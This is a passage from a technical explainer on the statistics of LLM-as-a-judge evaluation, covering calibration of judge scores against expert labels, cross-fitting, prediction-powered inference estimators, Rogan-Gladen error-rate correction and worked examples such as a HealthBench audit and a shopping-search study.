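A correct calibration function gives the mean outcome at each score, and these means vary less than the individual outcomes. If the data are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.70, and the grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of only 0.175. About 5.5% of grades would then be more than 0.4 below average, compared with 1.1% of calibrated scores, so counting low calibrated scores would greatly underestimate the number of bad responses. An evaluator who wants that number can define a new outcome, equal to 1 if the grade is below a chosen limit and 0 otherwise, and estimate how its mean depends on the score.

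### Adding response length

Two responses can have the same score for different reasons. Judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality, so a score of 0.8 might correspond to a mean grade of 0.8 for short responses and 0.6 for long ones. If half the policy's responses with that score are long, f(0.8) is 0.7, which is the correct overall average but too low for the short responses and too high for the long ones.

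Landesberg and Narayan recommend a *two-stage* calibration that takes length into account:

1. Fit a smooth prediction of the outcome from both the score and the length. They use splines, which are curves made of joined pieces, with a penalty that discourages extreme shapes. The result is a single number for each response, called the *index*.
2. Rank the responses by this index and apply isotonic regression to the ranks.

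For example, suppose the labels suggest that each word beyond 200 lowers the expected grade by 0.0005 at a given score. A simple index would be S − 0.0005 × (words − 200):

| Response | Score | Words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 200 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 600 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.70 | 200 | 0.70 |

B has the highest score but the lowest index. The isotonic step then requires only that the expected grade never fall as the *index* rises, and it still preserves the mean of the labels. The expected grade can now fall as the score rises, so a two-stage fit can also fit the dip caused by flattery if there are enough labels to detect it.

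The labels determine how the index changes with length, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide beforehand that long responses are worse. If experts prefer longer answers at a given score, the index will rise with length. The method therefore can't remove a preference that is also present in the labels. If the expert, or the stronger model standing in for one, also overrates long responses, the calibrated scores for those responses will be too high.

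In the Arena experiment, including length improved the ranking of policies but made the estimates of their values slightly less accurate. The share of policy pairs in the correct order rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, averaged over all sample sizes and label fractions, while the typical error in the estimated values rose from 0.022 to 0.026. Both errors are far below the 0.083 of uncalibrated scores. The ranking figures include the deliberately unhelpful policy, but the error figures do not. The error may have risen because the two-stage model has more to estimate, and the smallest runs had only 25 labels. With a single fixed policy there is nothing to rank, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the version with length.

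### Checking the fit with cross-fitting

The residuals Y − f(S) on the labelled responses understate the error of f on new responses, because f was fitted to those same labels. Their mean doesn't help measure this error, because isotonic regression makes it exactly zero, even for a judge that scores at random.

The six labels show how large the problem can be. The last two columns of the table below give the prediction for each response from a function fitted to the other five. The function is a straight line between neighbouring labelled scores and flat below the lowest and above the highest.

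| Score | Grade | Fit to all six | Residual | Fit to the other five | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.525 | +0.175 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.65 | +0.25 |

The root-mean-square residual is 0.04 for labels used to fit the calibration function and 0.21 for labels held out of the fit. An evaluator who relied on the smaller figure would underestimate the calibrated scores' typical error by a factor of about five.

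With 100 labels the gap is much smaller, but not zero. If the scores were pure noise, an isotonic fit to 100 labels would still seem to explain about 4% of the variance in grades. A two-stage fit is more flexible and can fit noise more closely.

*Cross-fitting* avoids the problem without giving up any labels. The evaluator divides the 100 labelled responses into, say, five groups of 20. She fits the function to 80 responses, uses it to predict the other 20, and repeats this until every response has a prediction from a function fitted without its label. For a two-stage calibration, she refits both stages each time. She then fits the final function to all 100 labels and applies it to the unlabelled responses. She uses the cross-fitted predictions to compute residuals.

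Responses to the same prompt belong in the same group. Otherwise, the function is fitted to responses very similar to the ones it predicts. Landesberg and Narayan assign groups by a fixed rule based on the prompt's identifier and advise removing duplicates from the labelled sample. Cross-fitting doesn't remove the optimistic bias that comes from choosing or tuning the judge on the same labels.

The cross-fitted residuals can show that the fitted function has the wrong shape. If they are mostly negative among the highest scores and mostly positive just below, the outcome may fall as scores approach the top of the range, a decline that isotonic regression would have flattened. The residuals don't show how much the function would change with a different sample of 100 labels, so a confidence interval has to account for that separately.

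### Scores outside the labelled range

The labelled scores in the example run from 0.3 to 0.8. Outside that range, isotonic regression has no labels to average, so it uses the nearest fitted value. It predicts 0.2 for an unlabelled response that scores 0.1 and 0.9 for one that scores 0.95. Keeping the function flat beyond both ends is a convention, because any extension that never decreases would fit the six labels equally well.

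Even if we assume only that the function rises, the mean outcome below the labelled range must be between 0 and the fitted value at the edge. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 responses score below every labelled response, and the fitted value at the edge is 0.4. The true mean grade of those 200 responses could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so they could contribute between 0 and 0.04 to the policy's mean. The flat extension uses the maximum, 0.04. If the function might fall, they could contribute up to 0.10. A standard confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the flat extension as correct.

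Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting a level for the policy when the function is flat at the boundary and more than 5% of scores lie outside the labelled range. They would report only rankings and bounds until someone has labelled responses in the missing region. *CJE*, the software that accompanies the paper, attaches a "REFUSE-LEVEL" badge to such estimates.

Labelling a large enough random sample from the same policy keeps the problem small. With m labels and no tied scores, an unlabelled response has a 1 in m + 1 chance of scoring below all the labelled ones and the same chance of scoring above them. With 100 labels, about 2% of responses fall outside the labelled range, too few to move the average much. With ten labels, which the *CJE* documentation calls the practical minimum, 18% fall outside it. The problem can also be serious with more labels if the evaluator labelled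 only part of the score range or applies the function to a policy whose scores are much lower or higher.

### The HealthBench audit

The examples so far are invented, and the Arena labels came from another model. The *CJE* documentation also reports an audit against physicians' judgements, using data from *HealthBench*, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic healthcare conversations with grading criteria written by medical experts. The audit covers 29,511 records, each containing a response, one criterion and physicians' grades.

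Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, regraded the records in a customised set-up that included their confidence. The outcome was whether a strict majority of the physicians had said that the response met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0, which are raw biases of −0.245 and −0.130 on a scale from 0 to 1. With almost 30,000 records, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

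The documentation then describes a replay in which the calibration could use only 5% of the physician labels, or about 1,500. The calibrated estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the figure from all the labels. That is a large improvement on 24.5 and 13.0, but it isn't evidence that the judges contributed much, because averaging the labels alone would probably have given errors of a similar size. The average of 1,500 random yes-or-no labels has a standard error of at most 1.3 points if the records are independent.

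The *CJE* documentation states that the replay was retrospective and used a single random selection of labels. The physician grades already existed and the researchers hid most of them, so the replay didn't test whether a team collecting new labels would get the same result. Repeating the random selection many times would have shown how much the 1.4 to 2.1 points depend on luck. An earlier version of the documentation made the stronger claim that both judges "converged to the physician ground truth", which the current version omits.

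That earlier version also reports that the two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories of criteria. Where the gap was that large, at least one judge must have been off by 36 points or more, well beyond either judge's average bias. A calibration function fitted to all the categories together can get the overall average right and still be badly wrong about one category, such as emergency referrals. An evaluator who needs the level for a category has to check the residuals within it, using labels from that category.

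The audit's figures are for these two judges with these instructions. They don't apply to HealthBench's published scores, which come from a different judge, GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI, which created the benchmark, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Even with such agreement, or a high correlation, a judge's scores can still be too high or too low on average.

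## How do a few labels correct the judge's average?

The judge in the running example gives the 2,000 responses a mean score of 0.80. On the 100 labelled responses, its mean score is 0.81 and the expert's mean grade is 0.70, so the mean residual is −0.11. To correct the judge's average, the evaluator adds this residual to it:

0.80 + (0.70 − 0.81) = 0.69

The same recipe works with any rule f that turns a score into a predicted outcome. The estimate of the policy value is the mean prediction over all n scored responses plus the mean residual over the m labelled ones:

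estimate = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))

The first sum covers all n responses and the second covers only the m labelled ones. In the calculation above, the prediction is the raw score, f(S) = S.

Rearranging the numbers gives 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.81), which is also 0.69. In this form, the correction works like the earlier one for sensitivity. The evaluator starts from the mean grade of 0.70 and subtracts 0.01 because the labelled responses scored that much higher than responses in general.

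### Why the judge doesn't have to be good

Because the labelled responses are chosen at random, their mean prediction has the same expected value, E[f(S)], as the mean prediction over all 2,000 responses. The first term of the estimate therefore has expected value E[f(S)], and the second has expected value E[Y] − E[f(S)]. When the terms are added, E[f(S)] cancels, leaving E[Y], the policy value.

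A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. If a judge gives every response a score of 1, the mean residual is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30 and the estimate is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, the same as the labels alone would give. If a judge gives good responses low scores and bad responses high ones, the estimate is still right on average, but it varies more from draw to draw than the mean grade does.

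The cancellation requires the evaluator to choose f without using the labels that go into the residuals. If she fits f to the 100 labels, she needs cross-fitted residuals.

### Choosing how much weight to give the scores

The evaluator can also make only part of the adjustment. Let Ȳₘ be the mean grade of the labelled responses, S̄ₘ their mean score and S̄ₙ the mean score of all the responses. The estimate becomes

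Ȳₘ + λ(S̄ₙ − S̄ₘ)

With λ = 0 this is the mean grade, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the plain correction the difference estimator, and it is also the original form of PPI for a mean. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed choosing the λ that minimizes the variance, which they call power tuning.

To find that λ, write σ_Y and σ_S for the standard deviations of outcomes and scores, and r for their correlation. The variance of the estimate has three parts:

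1. The mean grade Ȳₘ has a variance of σ_Y²/m.
2. The difference S̄ₙ − S̄ₘ has a variance of (1 − m/n)σ_S²/m. The factor 1 − m/n reflects the overlap between the two groups. If every response had a label, the difference would always be zero.
3. The covariance between the two is −(1 − m/n)rσ_Yσ_S/m. It is negative when r is positive, because a draw with unusually high grades tends to have unusually high scores, which makes S̄ₙ − S̄ₘ negative.

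Together they give

variance = (1/m) × [σ_Y² + (1 − m/n)(λ²σ_S² − 2λrσ_Yσ_S)]

This is smallest at λ = rσ_Y/σ_S, which is the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting outcomes from scores. Substituting that value gives the tuned variance:

(σ_Y²/m) × [1 − (1 − m/n)r²]

In the running example, both standard deviations are 0.25 and the correlation is 0.70, so λ = 0.7 and the estimate is 0.70 + 0.7 × (−0.01) = 0.693. The expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.5345. The standard error falls from 0.025 for the labels alone to 0.025 × √0.5345 = 0.018. The company would need 100/0.5345, or about 187 labels, to reach the same precision without a judge.

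With a correlation of 0.39, which is what Sood found in the public Arena sample, the gain is much smaller:

| Method | Standard error, r = 0.70 | Worth in labels | Standard error, r = 0.39 | Worth in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.0250 | 100 | 0.0250 | 100 |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 0.0197 | 161 | 0.0275 | 83 |
| Tuned correction (λ = r) | 0.0183 | 187 | 0.0231 | 117 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a middling judge helps less than one might expect. At r = 0.90, the 100 labels would be worth 434. The evaluator also doesn't know r exactly, and across its 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.79, the labels could be worth between 147 and 246.

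The judge's average bias does not appear in the variance formula. If the judge scored every response 0.1 lower, the mean residual would be −0.01 instead of −0.11, and both the estimate and its standard error would stay the same.

### When the plain correction is worse than no judge

In the table, the plain correction with r = 0.39 is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. Setting λ = 1 in the variance formula shows when this happens. The plain correction beats the labels alone only if

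r > σ_S/(2σ_Y)

When the judge's scores and the outcomes are equally spread out, their correlation has to exceed 0.5 for the plain correction to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the outcomes only 0.15, the correlation has to exceed 0.83. A judge that exaggerates the differences between responses can therefore make the corrected estimate less precise than the labels alone, even when it ranks the responses well.

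Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated this with outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1 and predictions equal to the outcome plus random noise. The variance formula gives the following values for their three noise levels, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases and counting the variance from labels alone as 1:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation | Variance, plain correction | Variance, tuned correction |
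|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, the correlation is about the same as in the running example, but the plain correction gains nothing because the noise makes the predictions vary more than the outcomes. Tuning halves the variance. In the simulations, the tuned method was essentially never worse than either alternative and clearly beat both at the middle noise level.

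Chen and colleagues found a similar difference with real votes from Chatbot Arena. For each of three pairs of models, they kept a random 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 predict the rest. The 90% intervals for one model's share of the votes had a mean width of 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain correction and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned one. The textbook formula gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26 for the human votes alone, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing, even with tuning. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46.

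*No Free Lunch* (2025) argues that tuning does not always help when labels are few, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same noisy data. Angelopoulos and colleagues claim that their tuned intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but that result is about large samples. For normally distributed data and a very large number of scored responses, the tuned estimate has a lower variance than the mean grade only if r² is greater than 1/(m − 2). With 100 labels, the correlation must be above 0.10, which most usable judges will have. With ten labels it must be above 0.35, and ten labels are too few to tell whether a judge's correlation is that high.

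### One formula with several names

The literature has several names for estimators of this kind. All of them add a mean residual to a mean prediction, and they differ mainly in how they predict the outcome from the score:

| Estimator | Prediction rule f(S) | Use of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | The same constant for every response | None |
| PPI | The raw score, S | Takes scores at face value |
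| PPI++ | A multiple of the score, λS | Shrinks or stretches scores to suit the data |
| Augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) | An estimate of the mean outcome at each score | Allows for any shape of relation |
| One-step estimator in *Causal Judge Evaluation* | Isotonic or two-stage calibration | Assumes that outcomes rise with the score, or with an index of score and length |

PPI in its original form averages the predictions over only the 1,900 unlabelled responses, while AIPW averages them over all 2,000. In the example, the unlabelled responses have a mean score of 0.7995, so the original form gives 0.6895 instead of 0.6900. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for a given set of predictions, AIPW equals their own estimator with a particular λ, here 0.95. The best λ also depends on which responses are averaged. Software that averages over only the unlabelled responses would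 report 0.665 for this example instead of 0.7, but the tuned estimate would still be 0.693.

PPI++ amounts to calibrating the judge with a straight line. The best-fitting line in the example is f(S) = 0.70 + 0.7 × (S − 0.81), and its mean over all 2,000 responses is 0.693. A line is enough for pass/fail verdicts, because a line can pass through any two points. Chen and colleagues show that, in that case, PPI++ is as precise in large samples as any method of this kind can be.

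With graded scores, a straight line may fit the relation between score and outcome badly. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gives ratings of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The mean outcome was 1 for the lowest rating and 2 for the middle one, and they varied the mean for the highest rating from 3 to 9. When that mean was 3, all the corrections were equally precise. As it rose, the relation became less linear, and the methods that estimated its shape flexibly gave the narrowest intervals. The variance formula shows how large the difference can be, if r² is taken as the share of the variance in outcomes that f explains. With a mean of 9 for the highest rating and 100 labels for 2,000 responses, the plain correction gives as much precision as 148 labels alone, the best line as much as 387, and a separate mean for each rating as much as 837.

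This example is extreme, and a more flexible fit is noisier when labels are few. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, the true relation is a line, and isotonic regression can only add noise. An evaluator with 100 labels and no sign of curvature in the residuals loses little by using the tuned line.

Landesberg and Narayan's one-step estimator computes the mean prediction with the function fitted to all the labels, which is less noisy, and the residuals with the cross-fitted predictions. The mean prediction alone is the plain average of calibrated scores. That average can be biased when the evaluator has fitted the function to some of the same responses, so Landesberg and Narayan add the residual term. Because the two terms use slightly different functions, the predictions cancel only approximately, but the discrepancy shrinks as the number of labels grows.

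### Unequal chances of a label

The general AIPW formula allows each response its own probability of getting a label, eᵢ. With Lᵢ equal to 1 for a labelled response and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [f(Sᵢ) + (Lᵢ/eᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))]

Every response contributes its prediction, and each labelled response also contributes its residual, multiplied by the number of responses it represents. If every response has the same probability m/n of being labelled, this reduces to the earlier formula.

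In the earlier variant with 80 labels for the 1,000 low-scoring responses and 20 for the 1,000 high-scoring ones, suppose the judge's scores are as follows:

| Group | Mean score, all responses | Mean score, labelled | Mean grade, labelled | Mean residual | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 | 12.5 |
| High | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 50 |

The mean score over all 2,000 responses is 0.60. The weighted residuals add (80 × 12.5 × 0.04 − 20 × 50 × 0.08)/2,000 = −0.02, so the estimate is 0.58. Without the weights, the mean residual would be +0.016, because most of the labels come from the group that the judge underrates. The correction would then move the estimate in the wrong direction, to 0.616.

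When selection probabilities are very small, a single label can have a large effect on the estimate. A labelled response that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection has a weight of 100, so a residual of 0.3 on that response moves the mean of 2,000 responses by 0.015.

### Each response's contribution

Statisticians get the standard error of such an estimate from its *influence function*, which measures how much each observation pulls the estimate up or down. For this estimator, the contribution of response i is

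φᵢ = f(Sᵢ) − θ + (Lᵢ/eᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))

where θ is the policy value. In practice, the evaluator uses her estimate for θ.

In the running example, suppose two responses each have a predicted grade of 0.60, but only one is labelled, with an actual grade of 0.75. The unlabelled response contributes 0.60 − 0.693 = −0.093, since it seems a little worse than average. The labelled one contributes −0.093 + 20 × 0.15 = 2.907, because its residual of 0.15 also represents 19 unlabelled responses. When we divide these contributions by 2,000, the labelled response raises the estimate by about 0.0015, while the unlabelled one lowers it by less than 0.0001.

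The contributions average to zero, and the variance of the estimate is approximately the mean of their squares divided by n. With the tuned line, the variance is 0.0306 for the predictions and 0.0319 for the residuals. The evaluator multiplies the residual variance by 20 because only one response in 20 has a label. The mean square is therefore 0.0306 + 20 × 0.0319 = 0.668. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0183, as before.

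About 95% of this variance comes from the residuals, which can be computed only for labelled responses. Scoring a million more responses with the judge would therefore reduce the standard error only from 0.0183 to 0.0179.

An influence function is *efficient* if no well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance in large samples than the estimator it describes, without further assumptions. Chen and colleagues, and Landesberg and Narayan, show that the function above is efficient when f(S) is the true mean outcome at each score. With random labelling and a fixed rule, a wrong f leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the residuals larger than necessary. The calculation also treats f as known, so it can understate the uncertainty when the evaluator has fitted f to only 100 labels.

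### Several judgements for each query

Some outcomes combine several smaller judgements. For example, a search engine returns a list of products for each query, and people judge the relevance of each product separately. *Precision@4* is the share of the top four results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extended PPI to such measures for an Amazon shopping service in India.

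The unit is the query. For each labelled query, the outcome Y is the Precision@4 computed from human judgements, and the prediction is the Precision@4 computed from the judge's verdicts. The correction then works as before, with m equal to the number of labelled queries. A hundred queries with four results each provide 400 human judgements but only 100 independent outcomes, because results for the same query tend to be good or bad together.

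The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the evaluator needs the expected Precision@4. This is the average precision over every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant products, weighted by the probability of each pattern. Divekar and Majumder point out that only the top K results affect the measure, so she needs only 2^K patterns, or 16 for K = 4. Covering a whole catalogue of C products would take 2^C patterns, which is too many to compute when C is in the millions. They multiply the probabilities for the individual results to get the probability of a pattern, which assumes that whether one result is relevant is independent of the others.

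For Precision@K, the evaluator needs only the probability that each result is relevant. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is their average, 0.65, whether or not the results are independent. The full list of patterns matters for measures that are not simple averages, such as whether at least one of the four results is relevant. The chance of that is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.994 if the results are independent, but it could be as low as 0.9 if they are not. Wrongly assuming independence would make the predictions worse but would not bias the corrected estimate.

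Divekar and Majumder tested the method on *ESCI*, a public data set of difficult shopping queries, using 30 labelled queries, 60,000 unlabelled ones and Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The standard error fell from 4.45 percentage points with labels alone to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give without the judge. Another table in the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean no gain. That may be a copying error, since it is identical to the figure for labels alone. The same table gives 3.45 for 300 unlabelled queries and 3.67 for 3,000, so a larger unlabelled set had little benefit, as the variance formula predicts.

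*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) also reports that the correction reduced bias from 1.04 points to 0.70 with Sonnet and to 0.29 with the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku. These differences probably mean little. The mean of a random sample of labels is unbiased in theory, so the 1.04 must be mostly chance. If it comes from the same 50 random draws as the paper's plots, its standard error is about 0.6 points.

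The researchers then used the method to choose between versions of the Indian service's search engine. One new version translated queries that mix Hindi and English and corrected their spelling. The other also kept Indian product terms such as "kurti" untranslated. Experts labelled 100 queries in two hours, and the judge scored about 8,400 more. The table shows Precision@4 under a strict definition of relevance, with all the percentages shifted to keep the real ones confidential, and the change in daily sales in a later experiment with real customers:

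| Version | Labels alone | Judge alone | Corrected | Daily sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing search | 61.1% | 74.9% | 55.3% | baseline |
| Translation and spelling | 65.7% | 77.4% | 60.3% | +4.07% |
| Also keeps Indian terms | 63.6% | 77.6% | 59.4% | +1.74% |

Divekar and Majumder conclude that the corrected estimates identified the best version before launch, but the evidence is thin. The labels alone give the same ranking, and the two new versions differ by only 0.9 points after correction, which is small for 100 labelled queries. When only the top result or the top two results are counted, the corrected estimates are slightly higher for the other new version. Divekar says that the judge alone could not separate the versions because an upward bias inflated all its estimates similarly, but a bias shared by all the versions would cancel in a comparison.

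The same approach could apply to an assistant's responses, where the outcome might be, for example, the share of a response's factual claims that are true. An expert would check every claim in 100 responses, the judge would check the claims in all 2,000, and the evaluator would use the expert's results to correct the judge's average share. Divekar mentions this use but says nobody has yet tested the method on it.

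## What if the judge only says pass or fail?

Many judges give a verdict but no score. The residual correction still works if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. An older method uses the judge's error rates to correct its pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

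Suppose the judge passes 1,400 of the 2,000 responses, or 70%. An expert has checked 100 responses:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Expert rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The judge's estimated sensitivity is 45/50 = 0.90 and its estimated specificity is 30/50 = 0.60, so Youden's J is 0.50. The policy value θ is now the share of all responses that the expert would accept.

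### Working backwards from the pass rate

The earlier equation for a judge's pass rate, sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), simplifies to

pass rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, θ = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 0.60. This judge passes 40% of unacceptable responses, so a policy that produced only unacceptable responses would have a pass rate of 40%. The observed pass rate of 70% is 30 points higher. Each 10-point increase in the share of acceptable responses raises the pass rate by 5 points, so those 30 points correspond to 60% acceptable responses.

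The raw pass rate is too high here, but it would be too low for a very good policy. With these error rates, the pass rate equals the true rate only when 80% of responses are acceptable. If 95% were acceptable, the judge would pass 87.5%.

The corrected rate depends on error rates estimated from only 50 labels each. If the true specificity is 0.65 instead of 0.60, the corrected rate is 0.35/0.55 = 63.6%. With 30 correct verdicts out of 50, the Wilson interval for the specificity is 0.46 to 0.72. Over that range, the corrected rate goes from 44% to 68%, even with the sensitivity held at 0.90.

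### When J is close to zero

The correction is far more sensitive to such errors when the judge is worse. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50 has a J of 0.10. If 60% of responses are acceptable, it passes 56% of all responses. With the correct specificity, the formula gives 0.06/0.10 = 60%. An estimate of specificity that is 0.05 too high gives 73%, and one that is 0.05 too low gives 20%.

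When J = 0, the pass rate contains no information about θ, and the formula divides by zero. The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If the judge with J = 0.50 passed only 35% of responses, the formula would give −10%, because the estimated specificity implies a 40% pass rate even if every response were bad.

Dividing by an estimated J also introduces some bias. By an approximation in Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 needs about 30 labels, split evenly between the classes, before the corrected rate is less biased than the raw one. Even then, the corrected rate can be too noisy to use.

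### An interval for the corrected rate

The uncertainty has three sources: the pass rate p, the specificity q₀ and the sensitivity q₁. If the expert rejected m₀ of the labelled responses and accepted m₁, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

The formula assumes that the labelled set is independent of the n responses used to calculate the pass rate. The weights on the last two terms reflect how common each kind of response is, so an error in specificity matters more when the policy produces many bad responses.

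In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000105, 0.000768 and 0.000648. Dividing their sum by 0.25 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.078. Only 7% of the variance comes from the pass rate, so more judge verdicts would barely help. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 0.075.

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate is unreliable when some counts are small. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts used to estimate each error rate, add about two passes and two fails to the 2,000 verdicts, and shift the interval's centre slightly. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.77.

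Simulations tested the interval for a judge with a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels. The true rate ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 10,000 repetitions at each value. The interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, whereas intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values.

A second test used human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge predicting which of two responses people had preferred. For each of six models, the researchers used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates, then estimated the model's win rate on the rest. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the actual win rate 95% to 99% of the time, and their average widths were 0.18 to 0.27.

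Good coverage doesn't mean that the judge was worth using. With random labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the variance formula simplifies to

θ(1 − θ)/m × (1 − r²)/r²

where r is the correlation between verdict and outcome. The average of m labels alone has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, so the error-rate correction is more precise only if r is above 0.71. In the example r is about 0.53, and 100 random labels with no judge would give a standard error of 0.049, well below 0.078.

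Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to beat human votes alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Dividing the labels between good and bad responses

An evaluator who can influence the mix of labelled responses can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues derive this approximate rule for the best ratio:

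m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

The factor 1/p − 1 roughly matches the natural ratio of bad to good responses. The square root then shifts labels towards the class on which the judge makes more mistakes. Their procedure starts with a pilot of, say, ten labels per class, estimates the judge's error rates from it, and uses the rule to divide the remaining labels between the classes.

For the judge in the example, the rule gives a ratio of 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, or 46 bad responses and 54 good ones. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, which isn't true of this judge, and minimising the variance exactly gives 52 and 48. The difference hardly matters, since even a typical random draw, with 40 bad and 60 good, gives a standard error of 0.080.

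The rule matters more when the policy is good. If 95% of responses are acceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the rule calls for 16 bad responses out of 100, while a random draw would contain about five. But nobody knows that a response is bad until the expert has read it, so finding 16 at random would take about 320 expert verdicts. Even the pilot would take about 200.

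Searching for bad responses among those the judge failed would be faster, but if every bad response in the labelled sample comes from that group, the estimated specificity is 1 whatever the true value. The evaluator has to record each response's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

### More than two grades

The same approach works for a judge with several grades. A table of the probability of each judge grade given each true grade replaces the two error rates, and you invert that table instead of dividing by J. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with 200 labels and a judge that avoided the extremes. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. Over ten repetitions, the judge's raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 265.

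The correction was noisier, however, and it did not help everywhere. There were 300 true "weak reject" papers. The raw count averaged 322, and the corrected count averaged 280 with a standard error of 12, almost as far off in the other direction. A six-grade table has 30 free probabilities to estimate, and some grades may have only a handful of labels. Merging rare grades reduces the noise but gives a coarser answer.

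### Error rates or residuals?

The example gives different answers under the two kinds of correction. The expert accepted 50% of the labelled responses and the judge passed 65% of them, compared with 70% of all responses. Both corrections start from the expert's 50% and adjust it for that difference of 5 points:

0.50 + λ × (0.70 − 0.65)

The plain residual correction uses λ = 1 and gives an estimate of 0.55. The tuned correction sets λ to the slope for predicting outcomes from verdicts, which is 0.55 here, and gives an estimate of 0.527. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction is the same formula with λ = 1/J. Here λ is 2, so the estimate is 0.60.

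The two slopes behave in opposite ways as the judge gets worse. The tuned λ shrinks towards zero, which leaves the average of the labels, while 1/J grows without limit. For a judge that is equally good on both classes, with half the responses acceptable, 100 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the standard errors are:

| Youden's J | Labels alone | Error-rate correction | Plain residual correction | Tuned residual correction |
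|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.245 | 0.063 | 0.049 |

The error-rate correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates. It leaves out the share of labeled responses that the expert accepted, which is itself an unbiased estimate of the policy value if those responses are a random sample.

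Chen and colleagues prove that, for random labels and large samples, even the plain residual correction has a lower variance than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that maximum likelihood, which also models error rates, is as precise in large samples as the tuned correction. It fits sensitivity, specificity and the true rate together to all the data.

They checked this in simulations with 2,000 responses and 20, 100 or 200 randomly sampled labels. True rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, and each setting had 1,000 repetitions. In the settings where sensitivity and specificity were equal, the tuned correction's 90% intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain correction's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (J = 0.2), the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide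 as the tuned ones.

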